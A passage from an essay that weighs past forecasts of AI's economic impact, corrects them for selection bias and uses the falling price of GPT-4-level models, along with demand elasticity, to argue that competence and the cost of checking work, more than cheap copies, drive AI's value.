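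| Goldman Sachs: 7% more output in ten years | Adoption | Open |
| Ramani and Wang: no growth above 3% | Missing skills and adoption | Right so far |
| Dourado: little effect on productivity | Adoption | Right so far, with some doubt |
| Acemoglu: at most 0.66% in ten years | Cost and adoption | Open |
| Caplan: no A before 2029 | Competence | Wrong by about six years |
| AI researchers: a famous open problem by about 2054 | Competence | Wrong by about 28 years |

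None of the optimists in the table based their predictions mainly on low prices. They expected better models and were mostly right, though several got the date wrong. The sceptics who predicted small economic effects have been right so far, but their reasoning often included wrong guesses about the technology.

### The forecasts that people remember

This list is biased toward striking forecasts, because those are the ones people quote years later. Todd also wrote in early 2025, correctly, that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while, but that forecast is unlikely to be quoted.

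Critics and enthusiasts also collect each other's mistakes. Aschenbrenner compiled failed predictions by LeCun and Caplan to support his optimism. Ramani and Wang cited a review of self-driving car predictions in which all 27 whose date had passed were wrong, including eight by Elon Musk. Both lists are accurate, but they aren't fair samples of predictions.

Selection affects forecasters' reputations too. Kokotajlo became known for a 2021 essay that described the next five years surprisingly well. OpenAI hired him a year later, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He may well be unusually good at forecasting, but one success is weaker evidence of that than it seems. Suppose that five forecasters in a hundred have real insight and get a bold prediction right half the time, while the other 95 get one right 10% of the time by luck. On average, 2.5 insightful forecasters and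 9.5 lucky ones will be right. So a forecaster we hear about only because a bold prediction came true has about a 21% chance of being insightful.

The remedy is to fix the questions in advance and count every answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives results from a tournament with 38 questions now resolved. Participants underestimated AI's progress on several tests, and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated it most. Todd's newer panel also underestimated progress. He thought AI would score 32% on a test of very hard mathematics by the end of 2026, and most of the panel expected less, but it reached 94% in September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that by July. But most panellists correctly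 expected no large effect on output or employment by now.

Forecasts from a survey about 2025 had smaller errors. Epoch AI reports that the median forecasts were mostly close, though they were 20 points too low on a test of hacking, seven points too high on the software test in the table above, and about half the true figure on revenue. The yearly State of AI Report has graded all 69 of its predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

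Even when someone else picks the questions, forecasters have tended to underestimate AI's competence and revenue, but not its effects on the wider economy. Fixed questions have their own bias, though, because organisers prefer things that are easy to score, such as tests, and AI improves fastest where scoring is easy.

### What happened when GPT-4 became cheap

Forecasts can't isolate the effect of price, because everyone making them also expected better models. The fall in market prices is closer to an experiment. In spring 2023, GPT-4 was the best model available, and OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. Other models have since matched GPT-4 for a tiny fraction of that price.

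Epoch AI measured how fast the price of reaching a given score fell on six tests. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Depending on the test and the score, the rate ranged from nine-fold to 900-fold a year, though the fastest falls were recent, so they may not last. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices fell roughly 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. The price of cheap models halved every 1.1 years and that of mid-range models every 1.55 years. These rates are slower than Epoch's, probably because the models in each price range also improved, whereas Epoch held the score fixed.

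In the formula for AI's value, competence stayed at GPT-4's level while the same budget bought 40 times as many copies after one year and 1,600 times as many after two. The exponent *b*, which measures how much extra copies help, determines how much more value that budget should have produced.

| *b* | Value after one year | Value after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 13 times | 175 times |
| 0.3 | 3 times | 9 times |
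| 0 | unchanged | unchanged |

Nobody has measured the value firms get from models of exactly GPT-4's level. But OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $2 billion a year at the start of 2024. If customers got $2 billion of value for that money, then at a *b* of 0.7 the same spending would have bought about $350 billion of value two years later from models no better than GPT-4. There is no sign of an effect that large, which would be hard to miss. Nobody has built a business by reviving Auto-GPT with a thousand copies of a GPT-4-level model, although the computing would cost almost nothing.

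As AI models got cheaper, customers mostly moved to better models rather than buying more copies, and developers made the same choice. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the cost of producing a model of a given intelligence fell about fourfold each year, but companies' spending on producing models rose about tenfold because smarter models were worth so much more.

Patel drew a similar conclusion in March 2025, according to TBPN Digest's *Dwarkesh Patel on AI acceleration, the missing ChatGPT moment for agents* (2025), a summary of an interview. Models already cost almost nothing to run and call centres were still full of people, so he thought usefulness was the constraint.

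The cost of checking helps explain this. In the earlier example, each attempt cost $6.72 for the agent and $10 for a person to check it. Making the agent 40 times cheaper cuts the total from $16.72 to $10.17, or 39%, and even a free agent would cut it by only 40%. Brookings found a similar pattern with installation. Costs have to fall exponentially for the share of visual work worth automating to rise linearly, and some tasks wouldn't be worth automating even if the system cost only $1,000.

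Lower prices did matter where answers are easy to check or mistakes do little harm. In just over a year before Altman's essay, ChatGPT grew from about 100 million weekly users to more than 300 million. OpenAI could hardly have served so many people, most of them for free, at GPT-4's original prices. In 2023 Google DeepMind's FunSearch drew about a million samples from a model that was weak even then, tested each one automatically, and improved on the best known answer to a problem in combinatorics. This result is consistent with the explanation that extra copies need a checker to be useful.

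This fits the threshold explanation well, since copies of a model below the threshold should add little however cheap they get. A multiplier fits too, but only if *b* is low for most work, in which case copying should also be worth fairly little at higher levels of competence. The too-early explanation is harder to test this way, because cheaper tokens don't change laws or reorganise firms. Still, firms have had more than three years to reorganise around AI of GPT-4's level, which has become almost free. That counts against the idea that GPT-4 was already good enough, but not against the same claim about the models of late 2026.

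The experiment is imperfect for two reasons. A small, cheap model that matches GPT-4 on science questions may be worse at other work, so the price of GPT-4's general competence has probably fallen more slowly than the price of matching it on those questions. Many users also switched to better models, so we can't see how much value GPT-4-level models would have gone on to produce.

### Cheaper use and total demand

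When a resource gets cheaper to use, people can end up spending more on it. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Economists measure how strongly demand responds to price with the price elasticity of demand, *ε*. If the price falls to 1/*k* of its old level, the quantity people buy grows by a factor of *k*^*ε*, and their total spending changes by a factor of *k*^(*ε* − 1). If the price falls 40-fold and *ε* is 1.3, people buy about 120 times as much and spend three times as much. If *ε* is 0.5, they buy about six times as much and spend 84% less.

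The extra use that follows a price cut is worth less per job than the original use, or people would have paid for it at the old price. Suppose a firm runs 1,000 jobs a month at $1 each, and they are worth $2 each on average. The price drops to 2.5 cents, and the firm adds 20,000 jobs a month worth ten cents each. It now runs 21 times as many jobs, but their total monthly value has only doubled, from $2,000 to $4,000.

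Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* reports that commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub rose sixfold in a year to 7.4 billion a month, and that GitHub had to add four million processor cores to cope. Agents drafted 110 million pull requests in September 2026, about six times as many as in March. Together with the shares that EconoTimes reports, this implies that other pull requests also rose, from about 90 million to perhaps 160 million. So far, agents seem to have added to the work that people start themselves rather than replaced it. The sixfold rise in commits does not mean that the world's software became six times as valuable, and better models did as much as lower prices to cause the growth.

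Growing demand also weakens revenue as evidence for the too-early explanation. If *ε* is above 1, AI companies earn more from an unchanged model when its price falls, even if no firm reorganises anything. To distinguish this from revenue growth due to reorganisation, we would need data on how much customers spend on models at each level of competence and what they use them for. OpenRouter, which sells access to hundreds of models and supplied some of Du's prices, could publish part of this data. If spending on GPT-4-level models has grown in jobs where a person still checks every result, then cheap copies are worth more than the rest of this evidence suggests.
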